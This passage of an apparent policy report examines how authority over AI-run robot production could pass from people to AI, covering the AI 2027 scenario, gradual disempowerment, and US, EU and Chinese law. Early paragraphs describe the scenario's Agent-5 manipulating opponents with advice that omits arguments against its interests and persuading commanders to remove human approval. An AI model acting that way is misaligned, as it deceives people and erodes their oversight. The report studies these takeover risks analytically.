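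After the vote, Agent-5 tries to win over the remaining opponents by lobbying, trading favours and giving excellent advice that leaves out arguments against its own interests. *AI 2027* says the plot would still make sense if Agent-5 were no better at this than a typical corporate lobbyist, because most of the people it has to persuade already want what it offers. In response to the objection that factory owners might resist, Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post notes that OpenAI was already worth more in 2025 than all American carmakers except Tesla combined, and so could buy a factory owner such as Ford.

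Alexander also thinks that events would move too fast for a public campaign or new safety laws. He thinks the outcome would depend on perhaps ten insiders, including the company's leaders, its alignment team and employees willing to make a fuss. The real attack drew a broader response, which 80,000 Hours says included questions from Congress, an industry pledge, disclosures by two other AI companies and a bill by Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence. But the companies themselves decided on all the actual pauses, which fits Alexander's view that insiders matter most in the short run.

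A refusal in one place also leaves everyone else free to go ahead. If 20 companies could hand robot production to an AI, and each had a 10 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one did would be 88 per cent. That figure assumes the companies' decisions are independent, which they wouldn't be, since a disaster at one company would frighten the rest and a success would tempt them. Still, it is much more plausible that someone would hand over control without effective opposition than that nobody would object anywhere.

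A company that handed over control on its own wouldn't get far today, because it would depend on suppliers, customers and workers who hadn't made the same decision, and any of them could slow it down. A large state would depend on fewer outsiders.

### A handover without a vote

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that there may be no moment when people notice a handover and can refuse it. Like Binder, they think that governments serve people partly because they need people's work, and they say the same of economies and cultures. Even if no AI seizes power or wants it, competition pushes each organisation to hand AI a little more of that work than it otherwise would. People's loss of influence in one area then spreads to others. For example, companies that no longer need many workers could spend their money on changing the law.

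A robot maker could gradually hand over control in a few years. It lets an AI plan the shifts, then reorder parts worth up to $10,000, then up to $1 million. The AI approves a change of screw, and later a change of motor. It drafts the sales forecast, and after several good forecasts the board routinely uses its number as the production target. Each step has a sensible business case and a manager with the right to approve it, but the company never meets to discuss whether the AI should control it.

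If the AI takes over a tenth of the remaining human decisions every quarter, after five years people make 12 per cent of the decisions they started with. The largest quarterly change is a tenth of the original total, and the last is little more than one per cent. The planners whose work the AI takes over find other jobs, so each transfer of control is harder to reverse than the one before, until the owner can stop the AI only by closing the company.

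Narayanan and Kapoor draw the opposite lesson from gradual change. If AI capabilities take a long time to have effects, people have many chances to intervene. For example, a company that dislikes how the AI orders parts can stop before giving it control over motors. This works well against errors, which show up as scrap and customer complaints, but less well when every step succeeds, because a company making record profits is unlikely to check whether people are losing influence.

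Narayanan may hold a similar view. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that he described in an interview a foreseeable future in which chief executives could leave most or all of a company's big decisions to AI. This account is second-hand, and the person giving it was baffled by the remark. If the account is accurate, a leading critic of sudden-takeover stories expects human executives to keep formal authority while much of the real authority passes to AI.

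The gradual version is more convincing than the four premises because it assumes less. Nobody has to weigh the total gain against the total risk, and opponents never get a single proposal to vote down. But some decisions can't be divided into small steps. A company can't build a fiftieth of a factory as a trial, and a lender or safety authority usually wants a particular person to sign. Companies can also measure how much control they have handed over in total. Anthropic's index does this for research, and it showed a rise from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent within six months. If a robot maker published a similar figure, its board could discuss it.

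### What the forecasts leave out

No well-known survey asks experts whether companies or governments would give an AI authority over robot production. Surveys about AGI mostly ask when AI will be able to do certain work, which doesn't show whether anyone will let it. Cotra and Lee's odds have the same limitation because they are about what AI systems could sustain without people.

At the time of his interview with Rodriguez, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2029, and he expected an AI takeover unless governments changed course. He gave a 25 to 30 per cent chance of a better future, with verified international agreements and a democratic process for choosing the values of the most powerful AI systems. These are his estimates of the overall outcome. The remaining 70 to 75 per cent is not the chance that people will hand over robot factories, because things could go wrong in other ways. He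 also gave a 10 to 20 per cent chance of a long plateau in AI progress.

Readers can combine their own estimates for the four premises. Someone who gave each premise an 80 per cent chance, and treated them as independent, would put the chance that all four are true at 41 per cent. That person's estimate should be higher, because the premises tend to be true or false together. For example, a race between two states makes leaders more willing to accept a risk and also makes objectors easier to dismiss.

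### Which power would go first

The argument is strongest for handing over process authority. Scheduling, ordering and tool settings involve thousands of quick decisions a day, so an AI in charge has an advantage over one that waits for approval, and rivals would notice it. A mistake typically ruins a batch or wastes a shift. Managers can also grant this authority in very small increments, and at Liuzhou they have already given some of it to ordinary software.

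Design authority is a harder case. AI may soon propose better robot hands than engineers do, but each new hand needs tooling and tests, and a person can review the design in the meantime with little added delay. Review also matters more here, because a design flaw goes into every robot the company makes. Engineers will probably keep signing off on designs for a long time, though their approval will probably become less of a real check each year.

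Boards have even less reason to give up the formal right to decide on new factories, which are expensive, rare and slow to build. An AI could still gain most of the authority in practice over how many robots are made if directors came to trust its forecasts. Only a government that believes it is in a race seems likely to grant that authority outright, as in the scenario's special economic zones.

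Handing over release authority gets the least support. Decisions about who receives a robot, what it may do and when to switch it off are seldom urgent, so companies gain little by taking people out of them. The possible harm is large, and buyers, insurers and regulators all have reasons to object. War is the exception, because an army that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't. In *AI 2027*, the American commanders dislike removing human approval, but they do it because Agent-5 has convinced them that China is building terrifying new weapons.

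## Who decides inside companies

A plant manager can usually let an AI plan next week's shifts without anyone else's approval. Letting it set a robot's safety limits or build a second factory needs approval from more people, and who they are depends on how the business is organised. In an integrated firm, one management controls the AI model, the robot and the factory, whereas in a chain of firms, a model developer, a robot maker, a supplier of plant software and a customer share the decision.

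| Power | Integrated firm | Chain of firms |
|---|---|---|
| Design | One management chooses the body and trains the model | The robot maker chooses the body, and the developer's model shapes much of the behaviour |
| Process | The firm's own plant managers | The robot maker's plant managers, within the options that the supplier's software offers |
| Volume | The firm's board | The robot maker's board, if customers place orders |
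| Release | The firm, until it sells the robot | The customer assigns the work, but the developer and the maker can withhold software |

### OpenAI's plan to build robots

OpenAI is moving towards the integrated arrangement. Altman told *TIME* on 26 August 2026 that the company would "definitely" make humanoids, according to Mossalgue's *Altman says OpenAI will build humanoids, opening a path beyond software*. The Decoder's *OpenAI starts with infrastructure robots* reports that OpenAI closed its robotics team in 2020 because it expected to reach general AI faster without robots. It then invested in the robot makers 1X and Figure and worked with them, according to eWeek's *Sam Altman Revives OpenAI’s Robotics Ambitions in Hiring Push*.

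OpenAI's plan to build a humanoid robot so far consists mostly of job advertisements. Engadget's *OpenAI is building a humanoid robot* reports openings for people to design custom actuators and to set up manufacturing and a supply chain. Altman hopes for a "cool demo" in 2027 and doesn't expect robots on the streets until a few years later. Humanoid.guide's *OpenAI confirms it will build its own humanoid robot* notes that the company has disclosed no prototype, production target or manufacturing partner. If OpenAI hires a contract manufacturer, it will have to share authority over the manufacturing process.

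Control over OpenAI's robots may depend more on who first uses them than on where they are first built. OpenAI wants its early robots to help skilled workers build infrastructure, and Altman told a Dubai conference in 2025 that "Data centres that can build other data centres aren't that far off". Dayanand (2025), in *Sam Altman predicts AI will soon build robots and data centres*, adds that such systems would grow without human supervision, but this is the newspaper's wording, not a quotation from Altman. If OpenAI used the robots on its own building sites, no outside buyer would have any say over what they did.

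### Tesla and the "robot army"

Tesla has started making its Optimus humanoid robot in Fremont, California. Its shareholder update of 21 October 2026 described the first units as production-quality, according to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026). Elon Musk, the chief executive, wants to make 20,000 a week by the end of 2027, about the million a year the line is meant to produce. Tesla Mag's *Optimus* (2026) reports that he told analysts reaching that rate would take at least a year and perhaps a little longer. Tesla hasn't said how many it has built. It expects to start delivering robots to other companies in late 2027, so until then it will presumably decide what every Optimus does.

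Musk has been unusually open about wanting to keep that power. On an earnings call in October 2025 he said he wouldn't feel comfortable building a "robot army" without "at least a strong influence" over Tesla. The Nightly's *Elon Musk claims Tesla’s self-driving Optimus can solve world poverty* reports that he wanted at least 20 per cent of its shares, which he thought would give him enough control over strategy without making him too powerful.

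Tesla's board had already offered Musk an award of 423.7 million more shares, about 12 per cent of the company, in 12 parts, according to R&D World. To earn each part, he has to raise Tesla's market value to a set level, from $2 trillion up to $8.5 trillion, and meet another operating target. One of these targets is a million robots. A table by Meridian Compensation Partners (2025) shows that he can meet the operating targets in any order, since the third part requires any three of the 12. He could therefore earn 11 parts without the robots, and would strictly need them only for the last, worth about 1 per cent of Tesla. But the targets also include a yearly profit measure of $400 billion, which may be hard to reach without selling a lot of robots.

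Shareholders approved the award on 6 November 2025 by 1.892 billion votes to 565 million, or 77 per cent, according to Tesla's *Form 8-K* (2025). Glass Lewis (2025), which advises investors on how to vote, had recommended rejecting it as excessively dilutive. SHARE (2025), a Canadian investor organisation, published a letter opposing it, citing Tesla's volatile share price and a need for better oversight. Although the vote was formally about pay, it also affected who would command the robots.

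A 20 per cent stake in Tesla would give its holder a lot of influence over shareholder votes. Holders of about 74 per cent of Tesla's shares voted on its directors in December 2026. At that turnout, someone with 20 per cent could win an ordinary vote with less than a third of the other votes cast. A merger with SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, would need the support of more than half of all Tesla's shares, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Shareholders Reelect Denholm as SpaceX Deal Terms Stay Unsettled* (2026). At the same turnout, the holder could block it with about 7 per cent of the other votes.

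Shareholders can remove Musk's allies from the board, but only slowly. Tesla's nine directors serve staggered three-year terms. In 2025 a majority of votes favoured electing every director each year, but the three directors elected in December 2026 still got three-year terms. The shareholder advisers Glass Lewis and ISS opposed the chair, Robyn Denholm, partly over the board's handling of that proposal, according to *Tesla Aktie* (2026). Tesla Mag's *95,6 % pour Elon Musk, 75,6 % pour Robyn Denholm* (2026) reports that she still won with 75.6 per cent, and Musk with 95.6 per cent. Replacing a majority of the board through these elections would take two annual meetings, and between those meetings the Fremont line would make a million robots at full capacity.

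Tesla isn't completely integrated, because it doesn't own Grok, the general-purpose AI model that Musk's companies use. Grok belongs to xAI, which SpaceX bought in February 2026. A shareholder proposal that Tesla invest in xAI got more votes for than against in November 2025, but it failed because Tesla counts abstentions as votes against. The vote was only advisory, and in January 2026 Tesla agreed to invest about $2 billion anyway. MarketBeat's *Tesla Explores Possible SpaceX Combination as Cybercab Takes Center Stage* (2026) reports that Tesla's board is discussing a combination with SpaceX, though the companies have no agreement and may never reach one. A merger would put Grok, Optimus, the robot factories and a planned chip plant under one management.

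### A chain with three companies in it

In January 2026 Google DeepMind and Boston Dynamics announced that they would put Google's Gemini Robotics models into Atlas, Boston Dynamics' humanoid. The carmaker Hyundai plans to use Atlas in its factories, starting with one in the US state of Georgia in 2028. A fourth company could supply the plant software, as Siemens does for UBTech.

Hyundai owns most of Boston Dynamics and is its most important customer, so it effectively decides how many robots to build and where they go. Google has power because it can refuse to supply its model or attach conditions, and that power is strongest when Hyundai can't easily get a model elsewhere.

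Robot makers sometimes change AI suppliers. Figure ended its collaboration with OpenAI in February 2025 and presented its own model, Helix, the same month. A developer can also cut off a customer. In June 2025, Anthropic ended most of the coding company Windsurf's direct access to Claude with a few days' notice, after reports that OpenAI would buy Windsurf. Both decisions were commercial, but a developer could also withdraw its model because it was worried about how a factory was using it. If a robot maker relied on that model to run its plants, losing it would put the company in serious trouble within a week.

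### What a developer can forbid

Customers must accept a developer's usage policy to get access to its models. OpenAI's October 2025 policy bars customers from using the company's models to develop weapons, or to automate high-stakes decisions without human review in several fields, including employment, critical infrastructure and the safety components of products. On a plain reading, a robot maker could let the model schedule the assembly line but couldn't let it decide alone how hard a robot's hand may grip before it stops.

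The customer decides nearly everything else, including how many robots to order, what work to give them and when to switch them off. It also chooses who does the human review and how much time they get. A customer that assigns one tired engineer to 200 safety decisions a day may well comply with the policy's wording. The policy also doesn't limit the number of robots, so a developer has very little authority over volume in a chain.

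Enforcement is even harder. A developer can monitor requests that pass through its servers, but since 2025 Google has offered a version of Gemini Robotics that runs on the robot itself, where Google can see much less. The robot maker may be better placed to notice misuse, because it repairs the machines and updates their software. Boston Dynamics and five other makers promised in 2022 not to put weapons on their general-purpose robots or help others do so. They can enforce this by refusing to sell or service a robot, though a determined buyer might manage without them.

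Wang (2026) argues in *Final Authority in AI Governance* that the developer should decide whether a model is safe enough to release, but its customer should have the final say over each important action. Wang reasons that the customer knows its own contracts and local rules and will answer for the result, while a developer that controlled such actions would have "authority without consequence". The paper also promotes a record-keeping framework that Wang had proposed earlier, so it isn't a neutral comparison.

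The argument works well for a stopped assembly line, because the customer loses the money. It is weaker when the robots could hurt people outside the company. In the earlier example of a $5 trillion disaster, the company running the robots would lose only its own $50 billion, so it too would have authority without bearing most of the consequences. This is a reason to let the developer veto some uses even after release, and perhaps a reason not to rely on either company alone.

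A company that develops both the AI and the robots lacks even this imperfect outside check. OpenAI can suspend a customer that breaks its usage policy, but if its own robot division broke the same rules, OpenAI's management would have to enforce them against itself.

### What directors can and can't give away

OpenAI's operating company is incorporated in Delaware, as are most of the largest American companies. Delaware law requires the board to manage the business or direct the people who do. Directors can let executives run the plants, and the executives can use software, but the board itself must perform a few acts, such as approving a merger agreement.

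Delaware's courts give boards a lot of room to delegate. In *Grimes v. Donald* (1996), a telecoms equipment maker had promised its chief executive a large payment if the board interfered unreasonably with his management. A shareholder claimed that the directors had abdicated. The state's supreme court disagreed, holding that a business decision isn't an abdication just because it limits what the board can do later. By that reasoning, a board could probably give an AI wide process authority even if taking it back would be expensive, but a contract that barred the board from ever taking it back would be much harder to defend.

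An AGI couldn't be a director of a Delaware company, because Delaware requires every director to be a natural person, but it could attend board meetings. In 2024 IHC, an Abu Dhabi holding company, appointed an AI called Aiden Insight as a board observer without a vote. If directors always followed such an observer's forecasts, it would have real authority over output but no formal authority, and the rule on who may be a director wouldn't prevent this.

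Another part of Delaware's statute may give directors a reason to have a human expert review an AI's advice. It protects directors who rely in good faith on officers, employees or a carefully chosen expert, and it describes the expert as a "person". A board that raised production on an AI's forecast alone might not get this protection, though courts haven't settled the point. The board would be safer if its head of operations had checked and signed the forecast, but she too could end up signing forecasts without really checking them.

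A board keeps its duty of oversight even when it delegates decisions. The Delaware courts set out this duty in the *Caremark* case of 1996 and later clarified it. Directors breach it if they make no real attempt to set up a system for reporting serious risks, or if they knowingly ignore the one they have. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of an ice-cream company after contaminated products had killed three people, because the board apparently had no system of its own for monitoring food safety. A board that let an AI design robot hands and never asked for injury reports would be in a similar position.

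Directors who receive the reports but judge them badly usually win shareholder lawsuits, because the shareholder has to show bad faith. Any money the shareholder recovers goes to the company, not to the people the product hurt. The duty therefore gives directors a good reason to keep an inspection system, but only a weak reason to refuse to delegate control when doing so is profitable and dangerous.

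Texas law governs Tesla, which moved its legal home there from Delaware in 2024 after a Delaware judge cancelled an earlier pay award to Musk. Delaware's supreme court restored the award in December 2025. The investor who brought the Delaware case owned nine shares when he sued. Tesla's bylaws now require investors to hold 3 per cent of the company before they can sue its directors on its behalf. In December 2026 that was about 119 million shares, worth nearly $49 billion. Shareholders voted three to one in 2025 to keep the threshold. A handful of very large funds could still sue, but small investors can do so only if they find enough partners to reach 3 per cent together.

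### What a German works council can demand

German employees can elect a works council, which represents them inside the company and has legal rights to information, consultation and sometimes consent. If the managers of a robot plant want an AI to run the assembly line, they have to inform and consult the council while they are still planning. If the council has to assess the AI, it can call in an expert at the employer's expense.

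Under the council's strongest right, the employer needs its agreement to introduce any system that can record how individual workers behave or perform. This would include much of the software that an AI needs to direct people on an assembly line. The employer also needs the council's agreement on shift times and overtime. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board with a neutral chair decides. So if an AI recommended running the plant all night, the managers couldn't start a night shift until the council or the conciliation board had agreed.

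Automation itself is harder for a works council to stop. In companies with more than 20 eligible employees, managers must negotiate with the council over major changes such as fundamentally new production methods. The council can usually force them to compensate workers, but it can't make them keep the old methods. It has no veto over the robot's design, the number of factories or the choice of customers. Its power over night shifts also ends once no employees work at night.

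The monitoring right has limits too. In January 2024 a Hamburg labour court rejected a works council's request to stop a company from letting its staff use ChatGPT. The staff used their own accounts through an ordinary web browser, and the employer couldn't see what they did. An employer that installed an AI to run its plant would find it much harder to argue that it couldn't monitor its staff.

### Unions, insurers and investors who have said no

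Organised workers have the best record of blocking machines. Dockworkers on the American east and Gulf coasts went on strike for three days in October 2024, partly over automation, and the contract they won kept a ban on port equipment that runs without any human involvement. In January 2026 Hyundai's South Korean union said that no humanoid robot would enter its members' workplaces unless it and management agreed. Hyundai plans to use humanoids first in Georgia, where the union has no authority.

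Staff at AI companies have power because they are hard to replace. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Google then let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped the promise in 2025, and employees had no formal right to stop it.

OpenAI's staff used the same power to support their chief executive, Sam Altman. In November 2023 the board removed him, which it had the authority to do. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered them jobs, and Altman was back within five days. Under a 2025 arrangement with Delaware's attorney general, a safety committee of the non-profit that controls OpenAI can halt the release of a model, presumably including one inside a robot. But if nearly everyone at the company wanted to release a model, the committee would face the same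 problem as the old board.

The insurance industry has begun preparing to exclude AI risks from cover, though not specifically those of robot production. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted policy wording to exclude claims arising from AI, and Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for the industry, prepared exclusions for generative AI for use from January 2026. A company with such an exclusion could still give AI control of its robots' design and production, but it would have to pay for more of its own mistakes. That could rule this out for a start-up whose lenders insist on insurance. Tesla, with a market value of well over a trillion dollars, could bear much more of the risk itself.

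Parts suppliers have delayed robot production mainly because of shortages, not because they objected to who or what was in charge. A maker of joint motors that was paid on time probably wouldn't ask whether an AI had placed the order. Musk wants Tesla to make much of Optimus itself because the robot has no existing supply chain, according to a summary of reporting by Benzinga (2025). Each part Tesla makes itself is one that an outside company can't refuse to deliver.

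## What governments can order, allow or forbid

A company that makes all its own parts doesn't need a supplier's consent, but it still has to obey the governments of the places where it builds and sells. Most laws that apply to robots concern whether a finished machine is safe and how employers treat the people who work beside it. European Union law mostly doesn't regulate who decides how many robots or factories to build, so an AI could probably take over that decision there without anyone breaking a law. This is less true of the United States and least true of China.

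### What an American president can order

In ordinary times, American federal law does little to restrict robot production. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration has no standard specific to robots, though it can fine an employer who exposes workers to a recognised hazard. People injured by a defective robot can sue under state law. These fines and lawsuits make unsafe robots expensive but don't limit how many robots a company builds.

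The president's strongest tool is the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law from 1950. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes its three surviving parts. Under Title I, the president can require a company to accept a federal contract and put it ahead of other work. Title III allows loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production. Title VII includes a power to form voluntary agreements with industry. Donald Trump used that power in June 2026 to get munitions makers to plan together, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*.

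Suppose an American plant builds 1,000 humanoids a month and the army places a priority order for 3,000. The plant has to fill that order first, so its commercial customers wait three months, but the plant doesn't build any more robots. The order gives the government some release authority, because it determines who gets the next 3,000 robots, but the company's board keeps volume authority.

The Commerce Department's rules let a company refuse a priority order for a product that it doesn't supply, or that it makes only for its own use and hasn't sold for two years. OpenAI could therefore have a good case for refusing an order if it built robots only for its own data-centre sites. The Act also excludes employment contracts, so the president can't use a priority order to make technicians keep working. A manager who wilfully disobeys a valid order risks a fine of up to $10,000 and a year in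 prison.

Allocation, a second power in Title I of the Defense Production Act, comes closer to control over how much a company produces. Officials can direct a company to stop or reduce production of an item, or to use its facilities for something else. In a war, they could probably make a humanoid robot plant switch to drones. But federal policy reserves allocation for cases in which priority orders can't meet defence needs or would badly disrupt supply. The Act is meant to get the government more of what it needs, so a president who used it to halt a robot plant because an AI was running it would have a weak legal case.

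The president also can't use the Act to take over the plant. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that Harry Truman couldn't seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. The Act then included a power to requisition property. According to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, Congress let that power expire in 1953, along with the powers over prices, wages and labour disputes.

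Subsidies probably affect the number of factories more than orders do. Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for the Act since the 2020 financial year, and the Defense Department's 2027 budget request includes about $30.4 billion for it. Under current law, purchases and subsidies that total more than $50 million for one industrial shortage need an act of Congress. The president must also make a formal finding, which he can't delegate, before using them. The law is unusual in specifying who must decide about production capacity, but the decision is whether to pay for a factory, and the company still decides whether to build one.

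Most of the Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them. They lapsed in October and November 2025, and Congress then extended them to January 2026 and again to 30 September (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026). On 2 September, Trump signed a stopgap spending law (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law*, 2026) that extended them once more (The Trucker, *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump*, 2026). The committee draft gives the new expiry date as 11 December 2026 (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) describes another short extension, into early 2027, as one of the likelier outcomes.

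A lapse would weaken the Defense Production Act, but a few of its provisions never expire. During the 2025 lapse, agencies couldn't issue new priority contracts, but they could arguably place further orders under contracts that already had priority, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*.

A House bill would renew the Act until 2031 but let presidents use priority orders only in a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. The committee approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026, but by August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate. If it became law, a president who wanted robot orders filled first because a rival country was building robots faster would have to declare an emergency, which presidents do fairly often.

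### Tariffs, a possible strategy and a voluntary accord

In September 2025 the Commerce Department opened an investigation under section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 into whether imports of robotics and industrial machinery threaten national security. The law gives the department 270 days to report to the president. If the department finds a threat, the president has 90 days to decide whether he agrees and what to do about it.

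Any tariff or quota resulting from the investigation could raise or lower American robot production. A 25 per cent duty on a $100,000 imported humanoid would add $25,000 to its price and help American makers. But the investigation also covers machine tools, presses and other equipment that those makers need for new factories. A company that imported $200 million of such machinery would pay $50 million in duty at the same rate before it built any robots. Trade law gives the president much more influence over where companies build robots than over how many they build in total.

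An American robotics strategy would probably work in the same indirect way. *Politico* reported in December 2025 that the administration was considering an executive order on robotics. The president can use such an order to tell federal agencies what to buy, fund and study, but can't use it to set a private company's production target unless Congress has already passed a law granting that power.

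The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has no legal force, though Trump called it morally binding. A company that ignored it would risk only its reputation and the president's goodwill. Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press and *Forbes*. No American law requires anyone to measure how much of a company's robot production an AI is directing, but the auditor and committee could in principle find out. Tesla and the specialist robot makers didn't sign the accord, although it could cover some robots through OpenAI and xAI.

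### The Pentagon against a developer

The best test so far of who prevails when a developer and a state disagree is a dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department over a language model rather than a robot. The department began using Anthropic's Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government. That September, it insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. This account comes from Anthropic's court petition, as described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

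The Pentagon argued that once it acquires a technology, it must be free to use it for any lawful purpose. On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply chain risk. The government had previously used that label only for foreign adversaries, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026). Hegseth's declaration also required military contractors to cut commercial ties with Anthropic, so the company could lose far more than its Pentagon contract, worth up to $200 million.

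A few days earlier, Hegseth had proposed the opposite remedy, using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide its technology. He never used it, so no court has ruled on whether the Act could force a developer to remove a safety limit. Anthropic might have argued that Claude without its two restrictions was a product it didn't supply, which is a ground for refusing a priority order. The government might have answered that it was the same software with different terms. Both arguments seem reasonable, and a robot maker could face the same question about a humanoid it had programmed not to carry weapons.

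Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used two statutes. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company temporarily in March and more fully on 27 August, when it won four of its five claims. She found that the department was free to choose another supplier but had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for criticising the government. She also found that the company had no hidden access to models in national security systems. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she thought the threat to use the Defense Production Act contradicted the official account, because it implied that the company was essential to national security.

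But Anthropic lost the second case on 25 September, when a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other statute. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions but held that the statute "hinges on what Anthropic does, not why". Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would stop the model from doing work the Pentagon considered authorised. The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the Pentagon, but it doesn't bar Claude from the rest of the government.

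The dispute isn't over. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to reconsider, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive, though three cases are a weak basis for a forecast.

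So far Anthropic has resisted the department's demand to remove its two restrictions, but it hasn't been able to make the department buy a model that has them. In practice this favours the state, which could buy from another developer. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department at about the time Trump issued his order. A developer that refuses to let its model control armed robots can't stop them from being built around a rival's model. Its refusal would matter more if its model were much better than the others, which may be why officials kept discussing Anthropic's newer Mythos model with the company while fighting it in court.

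In the case of robots, the appeals court's reasoning is more worrying than its decision. Engineers might design robots to reject unlawful orders, as the earlier discussion of coups mentioned, and that safeguard is also a restriction a supplier builds into its product. If the statute applies to what a supplier does, whatever its motive, a defense secretary could call a robot maker a supply chain risk for including the safeguard. The secretary would have to claim that the orders in question were lawful, but a court would review that claim only months later. Anthropic argues that the majority's reading presumptively covers every government contractor. That may be an exaggeration, since most contractors don't sell products that can refuse an instruction, but makers of autonomous robots increasingly will.

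### European rules for the finished robot

European law regulates the machine itself in more detail. The Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. It covers robots sold in the EU, and makers must assess the robots' risks, meet a list of safety requirements and sign a declaration that the robots comply.

Several of the requirements cover machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", which broadly means machines whose behaviour can change through learning. The maker must assess the hazards it can foresee from the way the machine's behaviour is meant to evolve. The control system must not let the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe. When software performs a safety function, the machine must record data about its safety decisions, and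 the maker must ensure that a log of safety software versions exists for five years after each upload.

The strictest rule applies when a machine relies on self-evolving behaviour from machine learning to keep people safe, for example to recognise a hand and stop. The maker can't certify that part itself and needs an independent assessment body to do it. An AI could invent a better way to detect hands every week, but the company would need the assessor's approval each time before selling it. It's unclear whether the rule covers a model that learns only before sale and then stays fixed, and a maker that wanted to avoid the assessor would have reason to argue that it doesn't.

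The regulation also makes the manufacturer responsible for a robot that an AI has designed. A manufacturer is a natural or legal person who makes a machine, or has it designed or made, and sells it under their own name. A company that makes machines for its own use is a manufacturer too, so European safety law would cover in-house robots, which an American priority order might not reach. An AI is not a person in law, so it can't be the manufacturer. A company may let an AI produce all the drawings for a robot it sells under its own name, but it remains responsible for the robot even if nobody there understands the drawings.

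Responsibility can also move to a buyer. Someone who changes a robot after its sale, physically or through software, becomes its manufacturer if the original maker didn't foresee or plan the change, the change creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and the robot then needs significant new protective measures. If a warehouse let its own AI reprogram its humanoids to run instead of walk, and they then needed new guards and a new safety control system, the warehouse would have to redo the safety assessment. Updates that the maker planned from the start don't shift responsibility, so a maker that sends frequent updates has a reason to describe its plans broadly.

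Article 14 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to a general rule on human control. Developers must design a high-risk AI system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, ignore or reverse the output, and stop the system safely. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

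Article 14 would cover some of an AI plant manager's work. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assigning tasks to workers on the basis of their behaviour or personal traits, and monitoring their performance. It doesn't include deciding how many robots to make, ordering parts or choosing a factory site. So a company could need a trained person to oversee the AI when it moves a worker from gearboxes to wiring, but not when it doubles the plant's output.

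Lawmakers have since delayed and narrowed these duties. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the requirements for the listed high-risk uses to 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to *The National Law Review*. The May political deal behind the law also removed machinery from the direct scope of the Act's product requirements, because the Machinery Regulation already covers AI in machines. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025), a review of American, EU and British policy on AI systems with physical bodies, had already described the overlap between the two laws as confusing and tangled. But the Machinery Regulation's requirements are about injuries, and none is as broad as Article 14 on whether an overseer is competent and free to say no.

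The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states had to put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or its link to the injury when the technology makes either excessively difficult to prove. They must consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. A maker also remains liable for defects caused by updates it controls.

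This liability gives a board a better reason to check an AI's designs than the directors' duties described earlier, because the money goes to the people who were hurt. If a bad finger joint injured 2,000 people and each received €50,000, the company would owe €100 million, and it couldn't avoid paying by showing that its AI had chosen the joint. The deterrent fails when the damage far exceeds what the company is worth. Liability also doesn't address harms that involve no defect, such as an owner using a perfectly made fleet to seize power.

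### China's targets, money and shares

Chinese authorities set targets for robots more openly than American or European authorities do, though the targets usually apply to an industry, not a company. In January 2023, 17 government bodies published a plan to double the density of robots in manufacturing between 2020 and 2025. According to the International Federation of Robotics, China had 246 industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers in 2020 and 470 in 2023, so the density had nearly doubled two years before the deadline. These figures don't show how much the plan contributed, because rising wages gave companies their own reason to buy robots.

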